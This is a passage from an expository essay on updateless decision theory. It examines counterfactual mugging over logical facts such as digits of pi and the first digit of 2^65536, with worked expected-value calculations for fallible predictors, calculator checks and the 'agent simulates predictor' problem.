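In Nesov's original counterfactual mugging, Omega tosses a coin, and a UDT agent that hears "tails" still gives heads the probability it had before the toss. Later in 2009, Nesov replaced the coin with a digit of pi. In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Omega announces that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8 and, because 8 is even, asks for the $100. An odd digit takes the place of heads, where an agent that would have paid gets $10,000. Omega makes no mistakes about the digit. (A predictor that can miscalculate it raises further problems.)

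If the agent gives each parity a prior probability of 1/2, paying has an expected value of $4,950, as it did with the coin. Paying is better as long as the prior probability of an even digit is below 100/101, or about 99%, so the exact probability hardly matters at these stakes. The agent still needs a justification for giving an odd digit any probability, because the digit is 8 and could not have been anything else.

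*Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty*, a 2020 LessWrong post, explains how the digit differs from the coin. A consistent world with heads and a consistent world with tails can both fit everything the agent knew before the toss. But any full description of a world where the digit is odd contains a contradiction, which the agent misses only because it hasn't done the calculation. The post also points out that in a deterministic universe the coin couldn't have landed differently either, so the agent lacks information about the coin and computing power for the digit. This makes the two kinds of ignorance look more alike, but the agent still doesn't know what an odd-digit world would contain.

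The best-known philosophical account of counterfactuals, due to David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, doesn't give the agent this probability either. On their account, "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true when B holds in the possible worlds most like ours where A holds. The 10,000th digit is even in every possible world, so every statement about what would have happened if it were odd is true, including both "Omega would have paid" and "Omega would not have paid". Some philosophers avoid this by adding impossible worlds. But ranking worlds by their similarity to ours doesn't give the probabilities the agent needs to calculate expected utility.

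A UDT agent already makes an impossible supposition whenever it considers a policy it won't adopt. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* calls this a big challenge for functional decision theory, while Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as "technical rather than philosophical". Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic such a supposition violates and how the violation affects other statements. They aren't sure these questions are meaningful, but think UDT needs an answer. The logical coin adds a second impossible supposition, about something the agent doesn't control.

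### What does Omega forecast?

If the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what the agent would have done had it been even. Running a copy of the agent doesn't reliably show this if the agent can calculate the digit, because the copy will find that the digit is odd. Suppose the agent's policy is to pay only when it calculates that the digit is odd. If the digit is even, the agent refuses and loses nothing. If the digit is odd, the copy pays, so Omega gives the agent $10,000 even though the agent would have refused to pay the $100 had the digit been even.

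Nesov's Omega prevents this by editing the copy. It finds the step that calculates the digit's parity, replaces the result with "even", and runs the rest of the program. The edited copy refuses to pay, so Omega gives the agent nothing. The edit doesn't create a contradiction, since the edited copy is only a slightly different program. But it may be hard to know where to make the edit. An agent learns about a coin from a report that Omega can easily change, whereas its knowledge of the digit may be spread over code that has no separate step for it. Nesov thinks the meaning of the question determines which part of the program is about the digit.

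A reader asked whether the agent should still pay if Omega used the number 0 instead of a digit of pi, and how Omega would then compute a counterfactual in which 0 is odd. The reply was that such facts affect much more of the agent's reasoning, so editing them would be harder but not different in principle. The reader was unconvinced and concluded that there is no objective answer to what a given program would do if 1 were even. The answer depends on Omega's code. An agent that knew the code and stood to gain enough would rewrite itself so that Omega computed the answer it wanted.

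The reader did see an objective answer to the question of what the agent would do if told that the digit is even. Omega can run the program unchanged on that input, because an input can exist even if the situation it describes is impossible. *Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* recommends the same approach and notes that UDT already treats a program as a map from inputs to outputs.

This only works if the agent can't check what it is told. An agent that can calculate the digit could again win in both cases by refusing if "even" is correct and paying if it is false, since a false report would mean the agent was inside Omega's forecast.

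If Omega edits the calculation itself, checking doesn't help. Another commenter suggested that the agent would then be uncertain about its own source code. When its calculation gives "even", either the digit is even or the agent is an edited copy and the digit is odd. The agent can therefore pay without believing that a mathematical truth could have been different. But it still needs a prior probability for each parity to weigh the two explanations.

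### A tower of five twos

A 2016 post on LessWrong examines a version in which the amounts at stake are close enough that the choice depends on this probability. Omega shows the agent its source code, which calculates the first digit of 2^65536, a number with 19,729 digits. If the digit is even, Omega asks for $10. If it is odd, Omega predicts whether the agent would have paid if the digit were even, and gives it $9 if so. The agent knows that the first digit is 2.

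According to the post, the agent has to consider about seven counterfactuals. The exact number depends on whether one includes the case that actually happens.

| What the agent supposes | What it needs to find out |
|---|---|
| The digit is even and it pays | its payoff, −$10 |
| The digit is even and it refuses | its payoff, $0 |
| The digit is odd | whether Omega would still be running the same code |
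| The digit is odd, and Omega in turn supposes that it is even | whether Omega's forecast matches what the agent really does |
| The digit is odd and its policy is to pay | its payoff, $9 |
| The digit is odd and its policy is to refuse | its payoff, $0 |
| It doesn't know the digit | how much weight each case should get |

The agent can't answer the third question from the code alone. The code specifies what Omega does after an odd result, but a world in which 2^65536 begins with an odd digit might differ from ours in other ways. For example, Omega might not exist. If there is no game in that world, the agent has nothing to gain there and should probably keep its $10.

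The fourth counterfactual is nested in the third. If the digit were odd, Omega would have to imagine an even digit, which would be impossible from Omega's point of view. The post assumes that the two suppositions are inverses. When the agent imagines an odd digit, and the Omega it imagines then supposes an even one, the result is the real world again, so Omega's forecast is about the agent's actual choice. This isn't guaranteed, and if changing "even" to "odd" and back led to some third situation, Omega might be forecasting how a different agent would respond to a different request.

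### Where the 39.11% comes from

An agent that could answer the first six questions perfectly still wouldn't know whether to pay. It would know that a policy of paying loses $10 in the even case and gains $9 in the odd case, but not how much weight to give each case. Examining either case more closely wouldn't help, because in each one the agent is certain of the first digit's parity. It therefore has to imagine not knowing the digit and ask what probability it would then give to each parity.

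The post takes this probability from Benford's law, which says that small first digits are more common than large ones in numbers that vary over many orders of magnitude. If the logarithms of the numbers are spread evenly, a number begins with the digit d with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d). Adding the probabilities for 2, 4, 6 and 8 gives

P(even) = log₁₀(3/2 × 5/4 × 7/6 × 9/8) ≈ 0.3911.

Powers of 2 follow this law well. Of the first 96, starting with 1, 38 begin with an even digit, or 39.6%.

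With these weights, a policy of paying is worth

0.6089 × $9 − 0.3911 × $10 ≈ $1.57,

so the agent pays. At 50% for each parity, paying would be worth 0.5 × $9 − 0.5 × $10 = −$0.50, and the agent would refuse. The two are equal when the probability of an even digit is 9/19, or about 47.4%. An agent that treats every unknown parity as a fair coin therefore makes the wrong choice here by the post's standard.

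The result also depends on the earlier question of whether Omega would run the game in the odd case. If the agent gives this probability z, paying is better only if z × 0.6089 × $9 is more than $3.91, so z must be above about 71%. If Omega's forecast is also unreliable, z times the forecast's policy dependence must be above about 71%.

It isn't obvious how much the agent should imagine not knowing. It has to set aside the first digit but keep Benford's law. It also has to set aside the logarithm of 2, because anyone who remembers that to eight decimal places can multiply it by 65,536 and find that the number begins with 2. *Two Types of Updatelessness* describes a similar balance, in which the agent should be updateless enough to pay Omega but not so ignorant that it no longer understands the problem. (Whether an agent should keep a 50% prior even after seeing a proof, as *Should logical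 probabilities be updateless too?* suggested in 2012, is a separate matter.)

### Which number did Omega choose?

A commenter on the 2016 post proposed avoiding the impossible world. The agent can ask why Omega chose 2^65536, rather than what would have happened if that number had begun with an odd digit. Omega might have chosen a tower of three 3s, which is 7,625,597,484,987 and begins with an odd digit, and a world where it does so is consistent. The agent is then uncertain about Omega, and its prior is an ordinary distribution over the numbers Omega might have used.

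Nesov had similarly pointed out in 2009 that one can treat the position of the digit of pi as random, so that Omega's choice of position serves as the coin toss. The philosopher Schwarz makes a comparable proposal about the agent's own act. He asks why Yudkowsky and Soares have their agent suppose a mathematical falsehood about its decision function, when it could suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses a given act. The latter supposition is contingent, since agents who choose each act are possible.

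In the commenter's version, Benford's law applies if Omega was always going to use something like a big tower of exponents. But if it might have used a digit of pi, the agent should mix in a uniform distribution. The digits 0 to 9 are half even, so let w be the weight on Benford's law and 1 − w the weight on a uniform digit. The prior expected value of paying is

w × $1.57 − (1 − w) × $0.50,

which is positive when w is above about 24%. The agent should therefore pay even if it thinks Omega was three times as likely to use a digit of pi as a tower.

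| How the agent thinks Omega gets the digit | Probability of an even digit | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| First digit of a number that follows Benford's law | 39.1% | $1.57 |
| First digit, with 1 to 9 equally likely | 44.4% | $0.56 |
| An even mix of Benford's law and a digit of pi | 44.6% | $0.53 |
| A digit of pi, with 0 to 9 equally likely | 50% | −$0.50 |
| Always the first digit of 2^65536 | 100% | −$10 |

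In the last row, the commenter's approach leads to the opposite choice from the post's. If the commenter's agent knows that Omega could only ever have used 2^65536, it has no uncertainty about Omega's choice, and there is no possible world in which it gets the $9, so it refuses to pay. The post's agent still imagines not knowing the first digit, and pays. The commenter has therefore replaced the original question with an easier one, which has the same answer only when Omega could have chosen a different number.

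An agent that asks why Omega chose the number also has to consider that Omega may be cheating. A reader of Nesov's post worried that Omega could look up the digit first and offer the deal only when it was going to collect. The reply was that Omega's decision to play doesn't depend on the digit. An agent that can't be sure of this should give some probability v to Omega having deliberately picked a number with an even first digit. If it otherwise uses Benford's law, paying is better only if v is below about 14%.

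### Can the problem simply state the weights?

Another commenter on the 2016 post thought the problem could be stated precisely without any of this. The commenter's version has two world-programs. In one, the agent decides whether to pay $10. In the other, the predictor decides whether to give the agent $100, depending on what the agent does in the first. The agent cares equally about both worlds "by fiat" and maximises its total winnings. Paying earns $90 in total, so the agent pays. If the prize were $9, paying would lose $1, so the agent would refuse.

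The post's author agreed that this makes sense if equal concern is part of the problem statement, but replied that otherwise we don't know where it comes from. The 2^65536 example was meant to show that an agent sometimes shouldn't care about the two worlds equally. Dai's equal weights for a coin toss reflected a known chance, but no chance process produced the first digit of 2^65536. Equal weights for the digit would have to express either what the agent values or what it would have believed before doing the calculation.

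Others on LessWrong think it is a mistake to look for one correct answer. On this subjectivist view, an agent's counterfactuals, like its probabilities, must meet some coherence conditions, but many different sets are acceptable. One agent could then use 39% and pay while another uses 50% and refuses, without either being irrational. *Validity Criterion for Logical Counterfactuals*, which its author calls a rough sketch, claims however that a single epistemic criterion decides which logical counterfactuals are valid.

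In some related problems the agent can choose well without settling the weights. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a game that it treats as equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Alice gets a high or low card and can show it to Bob, who then states his probability that it is high. Bob can't see Alice but is good at predicting how she reasons. Alice wants his probability to be low, so she is tempted to show a low card. But if she always does this, Bob will know that an unseen card is high.

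Suppose Alice loses p² dollars when Bob gives a high card probability p, and both start with a probability q that her card is high. If she never shows her card, Bob says q and she loses q² whichever card she has. If she shows only low cards, she loses nothing with a low card and $1 with a high one, for an expected loss of q. Since q² is less than q for any q between 0 and 1, hiding the card is always better under the prior.

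A comment on *Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* turns this into a problem about a logical coin. A pseudorandom number generator determines the card, and its output is a mathematical fact that neither player can predict. Bob only needs to know Alice's strategy, and he doesn't need to imagine a world where the generator gives a different output.

The post discusses a game in which Omega asks for $100 whatever the digit is, then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid if told the opposite parity. Whichever parity is the true one, an agent that always pays ends up with $9,900 and one that never pays gets nothing, so the weights don't matter for this comparison. They do matter if the agent may pay for only one parity. If it gives an even digit a prior probability below 1/101, it does better to pay only when the digit is even, because it will then almost certainly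 receive $10,000 without paying.

The same commenter points out that someone could accept this argument and still refuse to pay in the ordinary mugging. In this game, always paying is better than never paying even in the agent's actual world, whereas paying in the original problem means giving up money in that world for the sake of one that doesn't exist.

### Can anyone formalise the odd-digit world?

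Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argue in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that the standard theories of counterfactuals are inadequate for describing an ideal decision procedure. Ten years later, readers of *VDT a solution to decision theory*, an April 2025 LessWrong post, were still arguing over whether anyone could improve on those theories.

One reader thought the logical mugging had an obvious answer. In this reader's view, Omega should take a causal graph of the agent's mind, change the agent's knowledge of the digit and everything that follows from it, and see whether the agent pays. If Omega does this, the agent should pay. Another reader asked for an algorithm that could turn any mind into such a graph, and suggested trying it on something simple, like the language model GPT-2. This reader suspected that there is no unique way to do it.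 The right choice would then depend on Omega's method, and the agent might be able to trick that method, or might have to modify itself so that the method worked on it.

The first reader had no formal version, but suggested making the agent's mathematical beliefs an explicit input to its decision procedure. Omega could then change that input without changing the procedure. In the simple case where Omega explains the deal and then looks up the digit, the reader thought the agent should update on everything it learned before Omega announced the digit, and then pay.

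A third reader was more pessimistic because in classical logic a single contradiction proves every statement, which logicians call explosion. An agent that adds "the digit is odd" to mathematics that implies the digit is even can prove both that paying will make it rich and that paying will ruin it. The reader thought this was a problem for the digit but not for the agent's own choice, reasoning that a program can't prove what it will output because it would have to simulate itself, and the simulation would have to do the same, without end.

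The first reader replied that a program doesn't need to simulate itself to prove what it will do. By Löb's theorem, if a formal system can prove that "a proof of S would make S true", it can prove S. Consider a program that does A whenever it finds a proof that it will do A. The system can prove that such a proof would make the program do A, so it can prove that the program does A. If the program searches long enough, it will find this proof and do A, however bad A is. An agent therefore can't assume it will be unable to prove its own output, and it shouldn't do something merely because it has proved that it will.

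The first reader also hoped that logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before proving or disproving them, would help with explosion. An agent that doesn't know a statement is false, and stops reasoning soon enough, may never derive the contradiction. This is plausible for the digit of pi that the readers had in mind, which is too far along for anyone to calculate. It is less plausible for 2^65536, where the agent already knows the first digit and could derive the contradiction with one multiplication. The third reader accepted that the agent could still pay in the mugging, but thought that a formal account was probably impossible and that some subjectivity might be inevitable.

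## What changes when the predictor can get the mathematical fact wrong?

An Omega that calculates digits of pi on real hardware will sometimes get one wrong. Suppose that in the logical mugging it acts on the parity it computes, even when that parity is wrong. It asks for the $100 if the result is "even" and considers the $10,000 reward if the result is "odd". Assume for now that Omega predicts the agent perfectly and can only make mistakes in its arithmetic.

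*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* reduces the original game to a bet. An agent that can't yet calculate the digit writes a program to play on its behalf, and decides only whether the program pays when Omega asks. This amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If Omega can miscalculate, the agent is betting on the result Omega reads rather than the actual digit.

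Let q be the agent's prior probability that the digit is even, and let ε be the probability that Omega's computation returns the wrong parity. Omega reads "even" if the digit is even and the computation works, or if the digit is odd and the computation fails. The probability of an "even" reading is therefore

E = q(1 − ε) + (1 − q)ε.

A policy of refusing is worth nothing. A policy of paying is worth

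(1 − E) × $10,000 − E × $100 = $10,000 − $10,100 × E.

Paying is better if E is below 100/101, that is, if Omega has more than a 1 in 101 chance (about 0.99%) of reading "odd". The table gives the value of paying for several priors and error rates.

| Prior probability of "even" | Omega never errs | Omega errs 1% of the time | Omega errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $4,950 | $4,950 | $4,950 |
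| 90% | $910 | $990.80 | $1,718 |
| 99% | $1 | $99.98 | $990.80 |
| 100% | −$100 | $1 | $910 |

Errors push E towards one half, so they don't change the value of paying for an agent that starts at 50%. They raise it for an agent that expects an even digit and lower it for one that expects an odd digit. Doubt about the digit has the same effect as doubt about Omega. Paying is worth $910 both to an agent that is 90% sure of "even" and faces a perfect Omega and to one that is certain of "even" and faces an Omega that errs 10% of the time.

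### An agent that already knows the digit

Suppose the agent worked out the digit before it fixed its prior, so that q is 1. It refuses to pay a perfect Omega because it assigns zero probability to an odd digit. A fallible Omega reads the digit as odd with probability ε, so the agent pays if ε is more than about 0.99%. At an error rate of 2%, paying has an expected value of 0.02 × $10,000 − 0.98 × $100 = $102.

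This agent gets the $10,000 in a possible world, where the digit is 8, as it really is, but a fault makes Omega read it as odd. The problem is now Nesov's original mugging with a biased coin that lands heads with probability ε. An agent that conditions on hearing "even" still refuses to pay, and someone who thinks refusing is right in the coin version has no reason to change their mind. But someone who would pay in the coin version, and objects only to giving weight to contradictions, should now pay in the digit version too.

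If ε is between 0.99% and 99.01%, so is E, whatever the value of q. Paying is then better under every prior, so the agent doesn't need to settle what probability to give a mathematical falsehood. This result depends on the large reward. In the game with 2^65536, where the agent pays $10 or receives $9, paying is better only if E is below 9/19. An agent that uses Benford's law gives "even" a probability of 39.1%. E rises towards one half as Omega's error rate increases, so this agent stops paying once the error rate exceeds about 38%. An agent certain of "even" would pay only if Omega were wrong more than 10/19 (about 53%) of the time.

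In the opposite case, the agent knows that the digit is odd, but Omega mistakenly announces that it is even and asks for $100. With an error rate of 1%, a policy of paying is still worth 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $100 = $9,899, so the agent pays (assuming it can't persuade Omega to redo the calculation). An agent that would refuse in this situation gets nothing in the 99% of cases where Omega computes the digit correctly.

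With higher stakes, a much smaller error rate is enough. In Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012), the agent wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Omega has calculated that the millionth digit of pi is odd, so it has given the agent control of a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If the digit had been even, Omega would have given control to an agent that wants only staples, in a universe that could produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. The paperclip agent checks the digit and gets the same answer. The staple agent then asks for control, arguing that before they knew the digit, they would both have wanted to commit to a deal in which whichever agent received control gave it to the other.

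Dai's Omega makes no mistakes. Suppose instead that it misreads odd digits with probability ε, and that the staple agent would hand over control exactly when the paperclip agent would. To a paperclip agent that is certain the digit is odd, the exchange is worth

ε × 10²⁰ − (1 − ε) × 10¹⁰ paperclips.

This is positive if Omega's arithmetic fails more than about once in ten billion calculations. Few agents could rule out an error rate that small.

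### When the same fault spoils the forecast

Omega's forecast of the agent can also fail. We then multiply the expected reward by D, the forecast's policy dependence. If D is 0.9, an agent certain of "even" should pay when 0.9ε × $10,000 exceeds (1 − ε) × $100, that is, when ε is above 1/91, or about 1.1%.

This calculation assumes that the two failures are independent, but a fault that makes Omega misread a digit may well affect its forecast too. An agent certain of "even" can get the reward only when the arithmetic has failed, so D has to describe only the forecasts Omega makes in those cases. If the same fault makes the forecast no better than a coin toss, D is 0 and the agent gets the reward equally often whether it pays or refuses. It should then keep its $100, even if ε is 20%.

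This affects an agent with a prior of 50% much less. With ε at 1%, Omega correctly reads "odd" 49.5% of the time, and its forecast then works normally. Paying is better than refusing by 0.495 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,900, only $50 less than if the forecast always worked.

### Random errors and fixed bugs

So far ε has been the chance of a random fault, such as a stray particle flipping a bit on one run but not the next. Whatever the digit is, the fault may or may not occur. Many computers instead go wrong because their program contains a mistake.

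The 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8 and the 10,001st is 5. If Omega's program starts counting at zero when it should start at one, it returns the 5 on every run, and Omega reads "odd". The program's output for this input is a mathematical fact, like the digit itself, so the same program, executed correctly, would return 5 in every possible world. An agent that knows both the program and the digit can work out what Omega will read, so it has no uncertainty for an error rate to measure.

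If the agent doesn't know whether there is a bug, it needs a prior probability β that the program returns the wrong parity for this digit. When β doesn't depend on the parity, it takes the place of ε in the formula:

E = q(1 − β) + (1 − q)β.

The arithmetic is unchanged, but the agent may be uncertain in two different ways. It may not know which program Omega runs. In that case, Omega counts from zero in some possible worlds and from one in others, and β is an ordinary probability. Or the agent may know the program but not have worked out what it returns. If the program in fact returns "even", a world where it returns "odd" is as impossible as one where the digit itself is different. An agent that wants to pay without giving weight to impossible worlds can therefore rely only on uncertainty about which program Omega runs.

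A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* distinguishes calculators from boxes. Once you have worked out a mathematical fact, you know what every working calculator will show. When you open a box, you mainly learn which possible world you are in, because similar boxes are full in some worlds and empty in others. A random fault makes Omega's reading partly like the contents of a box, but a fixed bug in a known program doesn't, because the reading is the same wherever Omega runs that program.

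Repeating the calculation separates the two kinds of error. Suppose Omega calculates the digit three times and goes by the majority. If each run independently fails with probability 2%, at least two runs fail with probability

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.12%.

An agent certain of "even" would have valued paying at $102 with a single run, but with three runs it values paying at about −$88 and refuses. If the 2% was instead the probability of a bug that persists across runs, all three runs give the same answer, and paying is still worth $102.

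Omega's record on other digits is also better evidence about some bugs than about others. A program that reads the digit one place too far along will return the wrong parity about half the time, so it has only about a one in a million chance of getting 20 widely spaced digits right. Twenty correct answers would therefore nearly rule out that bug. They provide no evidence about a bug that appears only after the 9,999th digit, so there the agent must rely on what it knows about how such programs get written.

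Another exchange in the comments on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* leads to the same point. One commenter thinks an agent can ignore how Omega works internally when the coin is physical, but not when it is logical. When asked about a world where Omega simply has the millionth digit of pi built into its code, the commenter replies that the agent would then need to assign probabilities to the possible origins of that world's program.

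The commenter suggests avoiding the difficulty by having Omega toss a coin to decide whether to check the digit for oddness or for evenness. The coin has the same effect as an error rate of exactly one half. Omega is as likely to ask for $100 as to consider giving $10,000, whatever the digit is and whatever bugs its program has, so paying is worth $4,950 to every agent.

### Can the agent win both ways by checking?

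Suppose the agent has its own calculator and checks the digit when Omega asks for the money. It refuses if the calculator shows "even" and pays if it shows "odd". The argument for this policy appeared in 2009 in the comments under Dai's *Torture vs Dust vs the Presumptuous Philosopher*, a post about how updateless agents should reason about their own existence. Nesov had claimed that an updateless agent doesn't update on its own mathematical computations, and a commenter asked why not.

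The commenter considers an agent that can't calculate the digit now but will be able to later, and asks what it should want its future self to do. If Omega simulates the future self, calculating the digit lets the agent keep its $100 when the digit is even and still collect the $10,000 when it is odd. The commenter concludes that "you win both ways" by updating on your own computation. In 2012, a commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* wrote nearly the same policy as a short program that calculates the digit and pays only if it is odd, and expected the program to collect the money.

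Nesov's reply became his post on logical uncertainty, where Omega defeats this policy by editing the result of the agent's calculation. A LessWrong commenter reached a similar answer in 2013. The commenter first recommended refusing to pay when the calculator confirms Omega's claim, then suggested that perhaps we should also assume the calculator gives the wrong answer in the counterfactual. The calculator would then agree with Omega in both cases, so using it would be pointless and the agent should always pay.

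The disagreement is about what the predicted agent sees on its calculator. To work out the amounts at stake, suppose the agent's prior is 50%, Omega's arithmetic is perfect, and the agent's calculator is wrong with probability δ.

If the digit is even, Omega asks for $100, and the checking agent pays only if its calculator is wrong, so it loses $100 × δ on average. If the digit is odd, its payoff depends entirely on the predicted agent.

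- If the predicted agent's calculator tracks the true digit, it shows "odd" with probability 1 − δ. Checking is worth 0.5 × (1 − δ) × $10,000 − 0.5 × δ × $100.
- If the predicted agent's calculator tracks the digit that Omega supposes, it shows "odd" only with probability δ. Checking is worth 0.5 × δ × $10,000 − 0.5 × δ × $100.
- If Omega overwrites the display with "even", as Nesov's edit does, the predicted agent always refuses. Checking is worth −0.5 × δ × $100.

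| Policy | Calculator wrong 1% of the time | Calculator wrong 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Check, with a prediction that tracks the true digit | $4,949.50 | $4,994.95 |
| Check, with a prediction that tracks the supposed digit | $49.50 | $4.95 |
| Check, with an overwritten display | −$0.50 | −$0.05 |

Even on the assumption that most favours it, checking beats always paying only if the calculator's error rate, δ, is below 1/101, the same 0.99% as before. A calculator that is wrong 1% of the time is slightly too unreliable, because it saves the agent an average of $99 when the digit is even but costs an average of $100 when the digit is odd.

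When the prediction tracks the supposed digit, a more reliable calculator leaves the checking agent with less money, because the agent gets the reward only when the predicted calculator malfunctions.

Checking can therefore gain at most $50 over always paying, while a wrong guess about the prediction can cost about $4,950. With a perfect calculator, the agent should check only if it is more than 99% sure that the prediction tracks the true digit, and this threshold rises to about 99.1% if the calculator is wrong 0.1% of the time. An agent that finds the "win both ways" argument fairly convincing should still pay without checking.

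### What would the calculator have shown?

It is hard to be 99% sure what the agent would have done, because the question may not have a definite answer. One commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues that the mugging is ill-defined if the agent verifies the digit. If the digit is odd, nobody can say what the agent would have done after verifying that it was even, since any proper verification would have shown it to be odd. This problem doesn't arise if the agent doesn't verify the digit, because Omega can lie to it. The commenter considers the possibility that the verification malfunctioned, but remarks that "now we're getting into doubting your own mental faculties".

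That objection is weaker for an agent that knows its calculator has an error rate of δ. There is then a possible world, with probability 0.5 × δ, where the digit is odd and the calculator shows "even". Omega could ask what the agent does in that world. The checking agent refuses there, so it loses the reward just as it does when Omega overwrites the display. But Omega would have to choose to ask this instead of what the agent is likely to do if its calculator works as usual, which is an equally clear question.

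A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* illustrated the underlying problem by asking what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. Someone doing long multiplication in decimal would get 38, but a computer that multiplies in binary never looks up 3 × 3, so it would presumably still get 39. Nesov responded, "Which 3*3?" He thinks the supposition is meaningful only once one has located the fact in a particular system.

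If an agent has a separate calculator, Omega can edit the result in at least two places, the agent's own reasoning and the calculator. If Omega edits only the reasoning, the calculator still shows "odd" and checking it works as the 2009 commenter expected, but if Omega edits both, checking loses the reward. If the agent also does the sum on paper, Omega must decide whether to edit that too.

If the digit is odd, supposing it to be even implies both that the agent pays and that it refuses. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* suggests that Omega should go by whichever conclusion has the shorter proof. Someone who assumes an even digit can quickly prove that a correct calculator shows "even" and that the checking agent refuses. Proving that it pays would require calculating the millionth digit. The rule therefore favours the prediction based on the supposed digit,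 and the checking agent loses.

Another commenter objects that the parity of some digits might have a very short proof, in which case the agent could lose the reward without having done anything wrong. The suggestion also covers only one way of building Omega, and an agent that doesn't know whether its Omega follows the rule still needs a probability that it does.

The right account should still let the agent use a calculator in ordinary bets. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, a 2013 post on work by Christiano and others, says that an agent following the right theory should pay in a mugging over a digit of pi, but calculate the digit if somebody offers a straight bet on it. In a straight bet that wins $10,000 on "odd" and loses $100 on "even", an agent that accepts only when its calculator shows "odd" expects $4,949.50 with a 1% error rate and $4,994.95 with a 0.1% error rate.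 Checking the digit in the mugging has the same expected values when Omega's prediction tracks the true digit. The "win both ways" argument in effect treats the mugging as a straight bet, which is correct only if Omega's prediction does not affect the agent's calculator.

### When Omega and the agent can both be wrong

If Omega can misread the digit, some predicted agents hear the truth. Take an agent whose prior is certain of "even", an Omega that errs 2% of the time, and a calculator that errs 1% of the time. The agent can get the reward only when Omega misreads an even digit as odd. Omega then works out what the agent would do on hearing "even", which is true. The predicted agent's calculator confirms this 99% of the time, and an agent that checks then refuses to pay. Checking is therefore worth 1% of $102, or $1.02, compared with $102 for always paying. Checking is still a mistake in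 this case, even though the calculation doesn't depend on what a calculator would show in an impossible world.

With a prior of 50%, both kinds of case occur. Give the "win both ways" argument its favourable assumption again, so that the predicted agent's calculator tracks the true digit, with its usual chance of error. Let x be the probability that Omega's reading and the calculator's reading disagree. When Omega reads "even", the checking agent pays with probability x. When Omega reads "odd", the predicted agent pays with probability 1 − x. Checking is therefore worth

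0.5 × (1 − x) × $10,000 − 0.5 × x × $100 = $5,000 − $5,050 × x,

and it beats always paying if x is below about 0.99%.

If the two errors are independent, the readings disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so

x = ε(1 − δ) + (1 − ε)δ = ε + δ − 2εδ.

Omega's errors reduce the value of checking as much as the agent's own errors do. If Omega errs 1% of the time, checking is worth only $4,949.50 even with a perfect calculator, so the calculator isn't worth using. If both err 1% of the time, x is 1.98% and checking is worth about $4,900.

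Using a calculator in this game can beat always paying even if the calculator is less accurate than Omega. The LessWrong commenter of 2013 thought that recognising a counterfactual requires a more accurate calculator than Omega's, which is a sensible condition for believing the calculator when the two disagree. Suppose Omega errs 0.1% of the time and the agent's calculator 0.5%. The calculator is wrong in about 83% of disagreements, but x, the chance of a disagreement, is only about 0.6%, so checking is worth about $4,970, more than always paying. With a perfect calculator and an Omega that errs 2% of the time, checking is worth only $4,899.

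The two error rates don't determine x, because the errors may be correlated. Suppose Omega and the agent both look up the digit in copies of the same printed table, and there is a 1% chance that the table has this digit wrong. Each still has a 1% chance of being wrong, but if one is wrong, so is the other.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 98.01% | 99% |
| Only Omega is wrong | 0.99% | 0% |
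| Only the agent is wrong | 0.99% | 0% |
| Both are wrong | 0.01% | 1% |
| Value of checking | $4,900.01 | $5,000 |
| Value of always paying | $4,950 | $4,950 |

With the shared table, the agent's check always matches what Omega read. If the table lists the digit as even, Omega asks for the $100, and the agent looks up the digit and refuses. If the table lists it as odd, the predicted agent looks it up, finds "odd" and pays, so Omega hands over the $10,000. The agent never loses the $100 and never misses the reward, although neither the agent nor Omega knows the digit any more reliably than before.

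A second copy of the table adds no evidence about pi, because it repeats any errors in the first. It is still ideal for the game, because the agent gains by matching Omega's reading, whether or not that reading is correct.

The agent therefore needs a joint distribution over the digit, Omega's error and its own error, because the prior for the digit and the two error rates aren't enough to determine the best policy. With the same prior and error rates, the best policy is to always pay in the independent case and to check in the shared case.

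Checking can be better even if the agent and Omega share only some of their errors. If j is the probability that both are wrong, then x = ε + δ − 2j. With both error rates at 1%, checking is better if j is above about 0.505%, so Omega must also be wrong in slightly more than half of the cases where the agent is wrong.

The distribution must also cover what Omega supposes about the table. If Omega reads "odd" and asks what the agent would do had the table said "even", the predicted agent looks it up, finds "even" and refuses to pay. Checking is then worth nothing, since the agent never pays and never gets the reward. With a shared table, the agent has the most to gain from checking and also slightly more to lose, so it should still check only if it is more than 99% sure that Omega leaves the table unchanged in its counterfactual.

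## What if the agent's beliefs and the predictor's computation depend on each other?

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem has much less computing power than the agent. It can't simulate the agent, so it bases its prediction on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and of how much the agent can calculate. The agent, however, can run the predictor's entire program and learn the prediction before choosing. This problem comes from Gary Drescher and is known as "Agent simulates predictor". *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* describes it as a case in which having more computing power appears to hurt the agent.

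Once the agent has run the program, it is certain of the forecast and of whether box B is full. Taking both boxes adds $1,000 in either case, so the agent takes both. The predictor can follow this short argument without simulating the agent, so it forecasts two-boxing and leaves box B empty. The agent's simulation correctly shows that box B is empty, and the agent leaves with $1,000. A weaker agent that couldn't run the program, and still thought the forecast depended on its policy, would have taken only box B and received $1,000,000.

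UDT as Dai defined it doesn't prevent this. The agent keeps its prior when it makes an observation, but here it learns the forecast by calculating, and the result becomes part of its mathematical intuition M. M then assigns the forecast the same probability, 0 or 1, under both policies, so the policy dependence a − b is zero.

### A version with proofs

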